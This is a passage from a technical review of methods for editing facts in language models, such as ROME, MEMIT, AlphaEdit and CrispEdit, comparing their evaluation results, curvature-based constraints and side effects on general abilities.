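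| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either spread to neighboring facts or failed on many paraphrases, while ROME's edits generally carried over to paraphrases without changing neighboring facts. This is the best early evidence that a second-order edit can generalize and stay specific. However, the comparison does not show how much the curvature contributed, because ROME differs from fine-tuning not only in using C but also in picking out one token and searching for a target vector that works after many random prefixes.

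MEMIT maintained this performance with far more facts. After 10,000 simultaneous zsRE edits, GPT-J correctly answered 96.7 percent of the edited questions and 89.7 percent of their rewordings. When ROME was applied to the same facts one after another, the figures were 21.0 and 19.6 percent.

Suresh and Hariharan confirmed AlphaEdit's original scores. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 99.3 percent and the paraphrase score was 93.4 percent. However, the neighborhood score had fallen from 89.5 to 69.0 percent, so AlphaEdit's guarantee evidently does not extend to all similar subjects.

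The method's success also depends on the architecture. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but reached an efficacy of only 45 percent on Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is the normalization that Gemma-2 applies after each feed-forward block, which rescales the block's output before the model adds it to the hidden state. An edit can therefore solve its equation for the layer exactly and still fail to pass the intended change to the rest of the network.

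Pass-or-fail scores can obscure how weak an edit is. In the ROME experiment on GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 98 percentage points for the edit prompts but 63 for the paraphrases. The new answer can also be more probable than the old one without being the model's most likely output. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, made 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL at once. The new answer was more probable than the old one on 65.7 percent of paraphrases but was the most likely next token on only 22.0 percent.

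### Consequences of a changed fact

None of the three main scores measures whether an edited model also gets the consequences of the new fact right. For example, if the Space Needle were in Paris, people near it would speak French, and it wouldn't be on a list of Seattle's landmarks.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The formula for Δk suggests that this happens because the second prompt does not contain the name "Space Needle", so nothing in it is likely to produce a key close to k\*.

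Ripple-effect tests directly measure whether a model's answers reflect the consequences of an edited fact. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, ran two of them, MQuAKE and RippleEdits. In MQuAKE, an editor might insert the fact that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister, and the model would then have to name the prime minister's spouse. RippleEdits covers other kinds of inference and also tests whether the model has lost knowledge it had before the edit.

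The table compares MEMIT with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new facts in the prompt, using MQuAKE scores for GPT-J with 16 edits at a time. The first scoring method checks whether each token of the expected answer is the model's top choice. The second lets the model generate 20 tokens and checks whether they contain the answer.

| Scoring method | No edit | MEMIT | New facts in the prompt |
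|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice for each token | 20.4% | 21.1% | 34.5% |
| Answer appears in generated text | 5.0% | 15.3% | 19.8% |

MEMIT produced almost no improvement on consequences under the first method, but under the second it achieved about 70 percent of the improvement that came from putting the facts in the prompt. GPT-J usually failed even with the facts in the prompt, so some of MEMIT's failures probably reflect the model's limited ability to combine facts. A fair test of an edit would compare its results with what the same model can infer when the fact is in the prompt.

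The scoring method also affected how editors ranked on CounterFact. MEMIT came first among four editors when the test compared the probabilities of two answers, but last when the answer had to be the top choice. Searching generated text for the answer can also count a word that doesn't answer the prompt. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one test accepted a passage because it later mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome.

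On RippleEdits, unedited GPT-J scored 54.3 percent with the generated-text method, while MEMIT scored 47.5 percent. The unedited model can pass the questions about existing knowledge, so a single score for the whole dataset is a poor measure of whether an edit's consequences follow.

### When the model has to answer by itself

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests give the edited model too much help. Many use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens regardless of what the model would have written. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and, for simplicity, each name is one token. If the model would have started with "Albert", the test still supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next name. The model can then get "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right and score two out of three for an answer it would not have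 produced. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses anything the model would have added.

Yang and colleagues designed what they call a real-world evaluation. The prompt includes an ordinary instruction to answer the question, the model continues from its own words until it produces a normal stopping signal, and another language model judges the whole answer. They also built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used the questions each model got wrong before editing.

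They made most of these changes in controlled comparisons on 3,000 questions, editing a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B each time. Their results, arranged in sequence, show how the score falls.

| Test, with changes added in order | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
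| Use a language model as judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last change lowered scores the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. The judge was instructed to mark repeated answers wrong, so part of the drop reflects the models' trouble stopping rather than a missing fact, though a user would still notice the problem.

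The study found an average success rate of 38.5 percent on QAEdit, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. This average covers six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, including two that store edits in added memory modules and scored only 1.2 and 21.6 percent. The second-order methods, ROME and MEMIT, succeeded on 58.5 and 55.2 percent of the questions, far below their usual scores.

Rewording the questions lowered success rates less than changing the test did. In Llama-3-8B, MEMIT succeeded on 64.9 percent of the original QAEdit questions and 56.6 percent of the reworded ones. Fine-tuning scored 57.6 percent on the reworded questions and also beat ROME and MEMIT in the other two models, by 11 to 15 percentage points in Llama-2-7b-chat and by 2 to 7 points in Mistral-7b. On zsRE, however, both second-order methods beat fine-tuning in all three models. These results do not support a general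 claim that using curvature makes edits carry over better to new wordings.

Performance fell sharply when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another. Under the real-world evaluation, ROME and MEMIT both scored 0.2 percent or less on QAEdit in all three models, while fine-tuning scored between 22.9 and 53.1 percent. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, but no method they tried in batches reached 30 percent for 1,000 edits.

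AlphaEdit, which Yang and colleagues did not test, is designed to prevent this collapse. It scores well after 2,000 edits, but those scores come from comparing probabilities. When Suresh and Hariharan had the edited models write text, it was often incoherent. They found a fault in the original text-generation code, but replacing that code fixed only the unedited models' output. They could not tell whether the edits or another fault made the edited models' text incoherent.

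When the number of edits was raised to 5,000, efficacy on CounterFact was between 48 and 50 percent in all four models tested, about what guessing between two answers would give. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.8 percent and Llama-3-8B at 69.4 percent. Accumulated damage should not reverse with further edits, so the results at 5,000 are weak evidence of a fixed limit. Some models' general abilities also declined.

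### Negations and true-or-false questions

Liu and colleagues used nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to test their claim that edits exploit shortcuts. They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They gave the edited model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still continued with "English". They also did the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and prompting with the positive one. Finally, they asked the model to judge whether the new statement was true or false.

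The table gives AlphaEdit's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the two middle columns, a lower number is better.

| Dataset | New answer to the positive prompt | New answer to the negated prompt | New answer to the positive prompt after a negated edit | Judges the new statement true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 70.9% |
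| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% | 65.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% | 33.5% |

On three of the datasets, the edited model usually gave the new answer with or without "not" in the prompt. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of a direct link from the subject to the new answer. The results after negated edits support this interpretation, because an edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue was not English should not have made the model say that it was.

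ROME's derivation suggests why an edit can carry over to negated prompts. In the Darrieux example, the word "not" comes after the name, so the key at the end of the name is identical in the positive and negated prompts. An edit at that token therefore adds the same vector in both cases. Only later processing can take account of "not", and the objective used to find v\* does not reward doing so.

But an unedited model also has to look up what it knows about Darrieux before it reads "not". Liu and colleagues do not report how often the unedited models continued a negated prompt with the old answer, "French". If those models often did, some of the failure comes from the models rather than the edits. The tests also came after 2,000 edits, so the results may reflect accumulated damage as well as shortcuts.

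Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they claim that every method collapsed on every dataset. On Wiki-CounterFact, none of the nine methods wrongly gave the new answer to more than 8.2 percent of negated prompts in Llama or 14.8 percent in Qwen. Ordinary edits also succeeded less often on this dataset, which Liu and colleagues take as further evidence that precise editing conflicts with understanding. They may be right, but in Llama, AlphaEdit still succeeded on 65.4 percent of the positive prompts and almost never gave the new answer to negated ones.

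On the true-or-false test, AlphaEdit scored between 16.8 and 47.3 percent on Qwen, much lower than on Llama. The scoring makes the edits look worse than they were because it leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but counts a change from true to false as a failure. Even so, a model that completes a sentence with "English" and then calls the completed sentence false has not learned the fact in any useful sense.

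Meng and colleagues published ROME before these criticisms, but their results partly answer them. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Neither passage simply repeats the word "medicine", so the edit did more than attach that word to Curie's name. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models with 50 different edits. When judging which text was more consistent with the new fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as text from the constrained form of fine-tuning, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

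The neighborhood score partly addresses the complaint that editing tests lack negative cases, because it measures whether the new answer spreads to other subjects. It does not cover prompts about the edited subject that should not get the new answer, which is where Liu and colleagues found the failures. Meng and colleagues also presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them.

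### Missed edits and edits that spread

Some edits fail even on the original prompt, which Baghel and colleagues call under-editing. Others change neighboring facts, which they call over-editing. In one of their examples, an edit changes the model's answer for the producer of the iPad to Honda, and the model then also names Honda as the producer of the iPhone.

To recover missed edits, they repeated the whole procedure from the edited weights until the edited model predicted the new answers about as well as it did with the ideal hidden state inserted by hand. The table gives the share of 1,000 CounterFact edits for which the model's top choice was the right answer, which is the new answer for edits and paraphrases and the old one for neighboring facts.

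| Model and number of rounds of MEMIT | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1 round | 79.0% | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, 4 rounds | 99.7% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-J, 1 round | 99.0% | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-J, 2 rounds | 99.3% | 80.7% | 66.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, 1 round | 91.7% | 70.3% | 29.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, 2 rounds | 14.3% | 9.7% | 6.7% |

In GPT-2 XL, repeating the edits recovered nearly all those that had failed. The gain on paraphrases was smaller, and accuracy on neighboring facts fell. In Llama-2-7B, the second round ruined the model, raising its perplexity on ordinary text from 42 to more than 9,000. PMET, a closely related method, improved slightly on the same model with a second round, so repetition does not always cause a collapse.

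Baghel and colleagues attribute the missed edits to errors in the approximate weight update. They found that most of the improvement came from repeating that update, since the ideal hidden state changed little between rounds. But MEMIT's formula would fall short of the required change even if the approximation were perfect, because it balances storing the new facts against preserving the old ones. In the two-input example, one round makes 50 percent of the required change and four rounds make 94 percent, while the disturbance to the old facts rises from 0.125 to 0.436, close to ROME's 0.495. MEMIT measures the disturbance in each round from the latest weights instead of the original ones, so repeating the edit gradually removes the protection its formula gave the old facts.

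To reduce over-editing, they instead added a constraint to the search for the target hidden state. The state had to make the model name Honda as the producer of the iPad while still naming Apple as the producer of one neighboring product. In GPT-2 XL, this raised MEMIT's accuracy on other neighboring facts from 52 to 86 percent, while accuracy on paraphrases fell from 38 to 36 percent. In GPT-J, accuracy on neighboring facts rose from 63 to 81 percent, and accuracy on paraphrases fell from 79 to 75 percent. With PMET on Llama-2-7B, the model collapsed, and accuracy on neighboring facts fell from 70 to 26 percent.

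### The step or the target?

An edit can fail because the computed step does not do what the derivation predicts, or because it does but the target is wrong. ROME helps separate these causes because its update makes the layer produce exactly v\* for the key k\*. If the model then responds as if a "not" in the prompt were absent, the problem is in v\* or in how later layers use it, and a better Hessian for this layer would not help.

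Missed edits mostly come from the step, since repeating it recovers them. The weak results on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL look more like a problem with the target, because after four rounds 99.7 percent of the edits worked on the original prompt but only 35.7 percent worked on paraphrases. Over-editing also seems to depend heavily on the target, since a single neighboring fact greatly reduced it with C₀ unchanged.

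The tendency to keep generating text after the right answer may have the same cause. The usual target contains only the words of the answer, not what should follow. A simple test would be to add a stopping signal to the target.

The cause of the collapse after many separate edits is harder to identify. An outdated C can't explain it in ROME, because the keys for a given text come from earlier parts of the network, so editing W changes neither the keys nor C. In MEMIT, C does become outdated, because a change to layer 3 alters the keys that reach layers 4 to 8. In both methods, the formula keeps the damage from each edit small but does not by itself limit the total, because small disturbances add up. Under the quadratic approximation, 1,000 equal edits do 1,000 times the damage of one edit if their directions are unrelated, and a million times the damage if they all point in the same direction.

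A larger target set is the obvious remedy for shortcuts, but these studies have largely not tested it. Liu and colleagues edited with either the positive or the negated sentence, never with both. Adding a requirement to any second-order edit can increase the minimum harm to performance on the retain set but never reduce it. An edit that has to handle paraphrases, negations and consequences may therefore need a larger change to the weights than one that only has to complete a single sentence, and the accuracy of the local approximation matters more for larger changes.

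## Can curvature constraints prevent side effects?

An edit that has to handle paraphrases and consequences may need a larger weight change, which is more likely to damage unrelated abilities. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured this damage in three language models with up to 7 billion weights. They applied four editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and tested the edited models on eight tasks, such as arithmetic, summarization and sentiment analysis. Over runs of up to 20 edits, scores fluctuated but tended to fall. A single edit with KN, a method that doesn't use curvature, reduced LLaMA-1's scores to almost zero on every task. Damage also accumulated with ROME, which does use curvature.

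Gu and colleagues concluded that edits change the weights too much and overfit to the new fact. Their method, RECT, keeps the parts of an update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. It reduced the side effects and kept more than 94 percent of the editing performance. But making a change smaller can also make it more harmful. In the pruning example with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and both weights equal to 1, the change (−1, 0.5) raised the loss by 0.75. Keeping only the larger part gives (−1, 0), which raises the loss by 1.0, because the change to the second weight had partly offset the effect of removing the first.

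In *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found that editing image classifiers, for example to recognize vehicles on snow, generally made them less robust to blurring and other image alterations. Methods that updated only a small part of the network could preserve more robustness.

Brown and colleagues also moved the weights gradually from their original to their edited values. As accuracy on the edited task rose, ordinary accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. The quadratic approximation predicts roughly this pattern, since half of an edit should have half the effect and a quarter of the damage. The match is only approximate because the quadratic approximation describes loss, not accuracy.

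### How CrispEdit filters each step

RECT and single-layer updates limit how much of the network changes. CrispEdit limits the directions of change, in five steps:

1. It runs the retain set through the model and computes K-FAC's two matrices for each layer to be edited, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients. In the main experiment, the retain set was up to 10,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and the edits covered one weight matrix in each of five layers.
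2. It computes the eigenvectors of A and S. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction is one direction in which the layer's weights can move, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. It marks the steepest pairings, until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature.
4. It computes the gradient Q of the loss on a batch of new facts and rotates it, so that each entry refers to one pairing.
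5. It sets the marked entries to zero, rotates the result back and updates the weights. It then returns to step 4 with another batch.

If the columns of U and V are the eigenvectors of S and A, the filtered gradient is

U((UᵀQV) ⊙ M)Vᵀ,

where M contains 0 for each marked pairing and 1 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The method therefore never has to build the enormous projection matrix for the whole layer.

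Suppose A and S both have eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. The four pairings then have curvatures 100, 1, 1 and 0.01. The first accounts for 98 percent of the total, so a share of 90 percent marks only that one. If the rotated gradient is [[3, 2], [1, 4]], with rows for output directions and columns for input directions, the filter sets the 3 to zero, giving [[0, 2], [1, 4]].

The filter keeps a plain gradient step within the flatter directions. Ikram and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step separately. If the rescaling comes after the filter, it can reintroduce some of the steep components the filter removed.

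### Why AlphaEdit's constraint is stricter

AlphaEdit protects the inputs that retained text uses but doesn't account for how later layers use the outputs. In the example, retained text uses the first input direction heavily, so AlphaEdit would remove the whole first column and leave [[0, 2], [0, 4]]. CrispEdit keeps the 1 in that column because it changes the layer's response to common inputs only along an output direction that barely affects the model's predictions.

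The earlier result that every direction AlphaEdit permits within one layer has zero curvature follows from the chain rule. Moving the weights in such a direction doesn't change the layer's response to retained inputs, so the derivative of every final output on those inputs is zero in that direction. The Gauss-Newton curvature consists of products of these derivatives, so it is also zero.

A change that leaves the layer's response exactly the same, as the stricter rule requires, is safe at any size, whereas zero curvature guarantees safety only for small changes. Even so, AlphaEdit did more damage in the tests below. Ikram and colleagues explain that its rule leaves too few directions available for the edits, so AlphaEdit has to treat moderately used directions as free to change.

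### A network small enough for the exact Hessian

To compare kinds of curvature, Ikram and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to 99 percent accuracy on MNIST digits. They then trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. During this second stage, they filtered the gradient with one of five matrices: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, K-FAC, EK-FAC or the input statistics alone. They varied how much curvature the filter excluded and compared how well the network still recognized digits at each level of accuracy on clothing.

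The exact Hessian preserved the digits best, and the Gauss-Newton matrix did nearly as well. K-FAC and EK-FAC followed it reasonably well. The filter based on inputs alone gave a clearly worse trade-off.

Only the matrix differed between these runs, so they isolate curvature's effect better than the comparison of ROME with fine-tuning. They also support using K-FAC when computing the Hessian is infeasible. But digits and clothes look very different, which may make it easy to change a network's behavior on one without affecting the other. Facts about the iPad and the iPhone probably share much more of a network.

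### Three thousand edits to a language model

In their main test, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the stricter style of evaluation proposed by Yang and colleagues, in which the model writes its own answer and another language model judges it. They also ran general benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), IFEval (following instructions), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

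The table gives results for the zsRE questions in percent. Single-layer fine-tuning refers to LocBF-FT, which trains one carefully chosen layer without using curvature.

| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | MMLU | IFEval | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 1.7 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
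| Single-layer fine-tuning | 69.5 | 59.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 54.0 | 75.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 55.0 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit made the most successful edits, and the edited model's benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. With the curvature already stored, CrispEdit made 3,000 edits in three to seven minutes, depending on the dataset, while AlphaEdit took six to eight hours.

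The unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence of safety, because ordinary fine-tuning also left MMLU almost unchanged while lowering IFEval by 24 points and GSM8K by 23.5. MMLU evidently misses much of the damage that these edits can do, so CrispEdit's results on IFEval and GSM8K are more convincing.

Single-layer fine-tuning preserved general abilities about as well as CrispEdit, so this kind of damage can be prevented without curvature constraints. However, more of CrispEdit's edits succeeded for a similar level of damage. The gap widened with 10,000 edits, where CrispEdit succeeded on 77.4 percent of the questions and single-layer fine-tuning on 53.5 percent. AlphaEdit succeeded on 0.3 percent, and its MMLU score fell to 22.8.

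Using curvature does not guarantee safety either. MEMIT also uses curvature, but its edits left the model's MMLU score slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

For edits that arrive over time, Ikram and colleagues add each new batch's A and S to running averages, so the filter protects earlier edits as well as the Wikipedia text. In batches of 100, this version succeeded on 71.1 percent of the zsRE questions and kept MMLU at 67.8. Success fell to 12 percent when they measured the curvature of earlier edits using only the answers, instead of the questions and answers together. That run also used batches of 500, so the change in measurement may not explain the whole drop.

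### Success depends on the prompt

The scores above come from prompts that asked the model to answer the question and marked where the answer should begin. Ikram and colleagues also gave the model each question by itself, as a user might. The table shows the percentage of edited questions the model answered correctly.

| Dataset | CrispEdit, formatted prompt | CrispEdit, bare question | AlphaEdit, formatted prompt | AlphaEdit, bare question |
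|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 80.5 | 57.4 | 70.1 | 48.1 |
| CounterFact | 79.4 | 38.4 | 74.9 | 50.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 72.9 | 73.9 |

CrispEdit's advantage doesn't hold for every way of asking. On bare questions, AlphaEdit beat it on two of the three datasets. The difference was largest on WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to facts. The unedited model already answered 16.4 percent of those bare questions correctly, so CrispEdit's edits added only 12 points. UltraEdit, another fast editing method, reached 55.4 percent and kept MMLU at 69.3 and GSM8K at 74.5.

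The benchmarks may be missing a side effect if the edits weaken the model's habit of stopping after a short answer. A formatted prompt could partly compensate, especially since Ikram and colleagues cut off answers to formatted prompts at the first full stop or line break. The judge was told to mark repeated answers wrong, so the same model could learn a fact and still fail on bare questions by repeating its answer.

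If so, a tighter filter should improve answers to bare questions, and it did on two datasets. When the excluded share of curvature rose from 70 to 99 percent, success on bare CounterFact questions rose from 15.5 to 45.3 percent, even though success with the format fell from 75.7 to 51.6 percent. Success on bare WikiBigEdit questions rose from 26.3 to 34.4 percent. But success on bare zsRE questions fell from 57.4 to 35.3 percent, so lost habits cannot be the whole explanation.

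### What a tighter filter costs

The same experiments show how protection trades off against the edit. The table's last column averages the ARC-Challenge scores after edits from zsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit. All figures are percentages.

| Share of curvature excluded | zsRE, edited questions | zsRE, paraphrases | CounterFact, edited questions | CounterFact, paraphrases | Average ARC-Challenge score |
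|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.4 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 31.5 | 52.3 |
| 70 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 54.7 |
| 90 | 71.2 | 57.9 | 79.4 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| 99 | 37.8 | 28.8 | 51.6 | 27.7 | 57.2 |

Excluding more curvature brought the average ARC-Challenge score steadily closer to the original 58.0, which is good evidence that the filter controls some side effect. Success on the edits first rose and then fell, probably because too little filtering left the model too damaged to answer well and too much kept it from learning the facts.

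The edits also carried over less well to paraphrases. As the filter tightened from 70 to 99 percent, the ratio of paraphrase success to success on the original questions fell from 86 to 76 percent on zsRE and from 76 to 54 percent on CounterFact. The two-weight example suggested this could happen, because a filter that protects steep directions blocks the edit from reaching paraphrases that depend on them. The results fit that explanation, but a tight filter also weakens the edits overall, and a weak edit may fail on paraphrases first.

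Ikram and colleagues chose the excluded share separately for each dataset, 70 percent for zsRE and 90 percent for the others. If they had used 90 percent for zsRE as well, CrispEdit would have been only about a point ahead of AlphaEdit on the edited questions and nearly three points behind on paraphrases. It would still have led in general abilities, because those scores changed much less.

### What a benchmark average can miss

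Ikram and colleagues report an average loss of ability below 1 percent. On zsRE, the mean of the five benchmarks fell from 64.2 to 63.8. That mean includes a 3-point drop on ARC-Challenge, which tests science questions, and a 2.5-point gain on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, so it understates the loss for someone who uses the model for science questions.

Each score comes from only 200 questions, so the drop is six questions and the gain is five. In a single run, either could be due to chance. The drop on ARC-Challenge looks more systematic, because the edited model scored below the original in 19 of the 21 combinations of dataset and excluded share. On GSM8K it scored above the original in 14 and below it in 6. The runs are not independent, because they all used the same 200 questions. However, the average ARC-Challenge score also rose steadily as the filter tightened, which suggests that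 the drop is real.

General benchmarks are also weak evidence about facts close to the edited one. The original model scored 89.4 percent on CounterFact's test of similar subjects, compared with 55.2 percent after editing with CrispEdit and 69.1 percent with AlphaEdit. CrispEdit changed many neighboring facts while keeping the benchmark average almost unchanged. Random Wikipedia passages seldom mention a given landmark's neighbors, so the filter is unlikely to protect them. Adding neighboring facts to the retain set might help, much as constraining one neighboring product did for MEMIT.

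The average loss was also much larger in a smaller model. After CrispEdit made 3,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, IFEval fell from 48.3 to 32.8 and ARC-Challenge from 52.0 to 42.0, while GSM8K rose by half a point. The mean of the five benchmarks fell by 6.7 points. Single-layer fine-tuning lowered it by 3.4 points, but its edits succeeded on 71.4 percent of the questions, compared with 77.8 percent for CrispEdit. In the conference version of the paper, Ikram and colleagues add tests on safety unlearning and still claim an average loss of less than 1 percent. This fairly describes the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but not for the Qwen model.

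### Why 100 samples were nearly enough

Ikram and colleagues found that estimating curvature from 100 retain samples protected an 8-billion-weight model about as well as using 10,000. They varied the size of the retain set from 10 to 100,000 samples, with the excluded share fixed at 90 percent. With 100 samples, the model scored 68.1 on IFEval and 75.0 on GSM8K. With 10, it scored 48.8 and 57.5, only slightly better than with no filter.

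One likely reason is that K-FAC pairs each measured input direction with each measured output direction. Every token contributes an input vector and an output gradient, so a thousand tokens can give nonzero curvature to as many as a million directions. The BERT pruning method described earlier did not split its matrix into input and output parts, so 1,024 gradients could give nonzero curvature to at most 1,024 directions.

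The filter also excludes only the steepest directions. Most ordinary English text probably depends on these, so almost any sample will reveal them. The five benchmarks are in English too, and none tests a rare language or a specialized skill that 100 passages would probably omit.

Even on the existing tests, 100 samples were not quite enough. Increasing the retain set from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the ARC-Challenge score from 52.0 to 59.5 and success on bare questions from 35.8 to 48.0 percent, but lowered paraphrase success from 66.0 to 57.9 percent. More data protected more of the model but again restricted the edit, so it generalized less well to paraphrases.

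### Direct edits with and without curvature

Several papers from November 2026 also change weights directly, but only one version of the method in *HypoLoop* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature to do so. The method updates scientific prediction models as new measurements arrive. A language model proposes which weights to change and which errors to emphasize, and a numerical solver computes the change.

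The solver can work in two ways. The linear fit treats the predictions as linear in the chosen weights. Let r be the prediction errors on the new measurements, J the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the weights, and J_R the same derivatives on a retain set. For squared error, and leaving out the weights on individual examples, the fitted change is

δ = −(JᵀJ + λJ_RᵀJ_R + ρI)⁻¹Jᵀr.

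This is a damped Gauss-Newton step. It includes the curvature of both the target set and the retain set, where λ weights the retain set and ρ provides the damping. The nonlinear fit instead runs Adam on the actual network, without a curvature matrix.

With both fits limited to the same pool of weights, the linear fit predicted better on 19 of 22 tasks when DeepSeek proposed the plans. When Claude proposed them, it did better on 17 and tied on two. The penalties on large changes were also scaled differently in the two fits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

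The choice of weights could matter more than the choice of solver, because a good local step cannot make up for editing the wrong weights. On Burgers' equation, a model of fluid flow, the unedited network had a relative error of 0.082. With DeepSeek, the linear fit reduced the error to 0.051, while the nonlinear fit in the same pool of weights increased it to 0.087. When the nonlinear fit could choose from all the weights, the error fell to 0.022.

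These results are mainly evidence about generalization, since they measure how well the network predicts later measurements, not whether it loses other abilities. As a safeguard, however, Li and colleagues test each proposed change in the real network on held-out data and keep the existing weights if no proposal passes. This check can catch damage that a curvature estimate misses, if the held-out data covers it.

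Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, let GPT-6 Astra inspect and rewrite the weights of small language models without using gradients or curvature. One edit changed 1,023 values in a model with 0.8 billion weights. It raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 29 points and its instruction-following score by 12 points, and left a coding score unchanged. Side effects can evidently be beneficial, which is another reason to report each ability separately instead of letting gains offset losses.

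Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, measured the side effects of targeted edits to image classifiers. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received requests such as moving one bird species to another class. For each request, the LLMs had a few images whose predictions should change and 64 reference images whose predictions should stay the same. They could run the network and rewrite its weights, but they had no gradients or curvature estimates. The first edit usually lowered overall accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Later edits repaired part of the damage, but accuracy still ended 3 to 4 points below the unedited network's. A small part of this drop is an artifact, because the accuracy test used the old labels and so counted successfully relabeled images as errors.

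Training the classifiers in advance to be easier to edit made the edits more successful but did not remove this drop in accuracy. The size of the drop depended heavily on the request. In standard networks, Opus's edits lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when they relabeled birds in a small convolutional network, but by only 0.2 points when they fixed a confusion between two classes in a vision transformer.

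The difference between these losses and CrispEdit's cannot be attributed to curvature, because the models, tasks and available information are too different. A fair test would give a curvature-based editor the same requests and reference images. Almost all of the agents' edits changed the final layer, mostly along the difference between the average features of the target and reference images. A second-order edit would also account for how strongly the reference images activate each feature, as ROME does with keys from ordinary text. In the final layer, the outputs are linear in the weights, so the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the exact Hessian. If curvature cannot reduce the side effects there, it is unlikely to do so in earlier layers, where the approximation is worse.

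## Can an edit remove a behavior and not only its examples?

A person who wants a phone number deleted from a language model wants it gone no matter how someone asks for it. A company that wants a model to stop giving out dangerous knowledge cannot list every question in advance. An edit that blocks only the examples used to compute it fails both of them. Privacy law adds the stricter goal that the edited model be one that training could have produced without the deleted data. In simple models, a second-order edit can provably meet that goal.

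### A guarantee for convex models

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines a removal as certified if nobody could reliably tell the edited model from one trained without the deleted example. Training involves some randomness, so editing and retraining each produce a range of possible models. For any set of models, the probabilities that editing and retraining produce a model in that set must be within a factor of e^ε of each other. That factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1, the value used in two of the paper's experiments. A looser version also allows a small probability δ that the limit fails.

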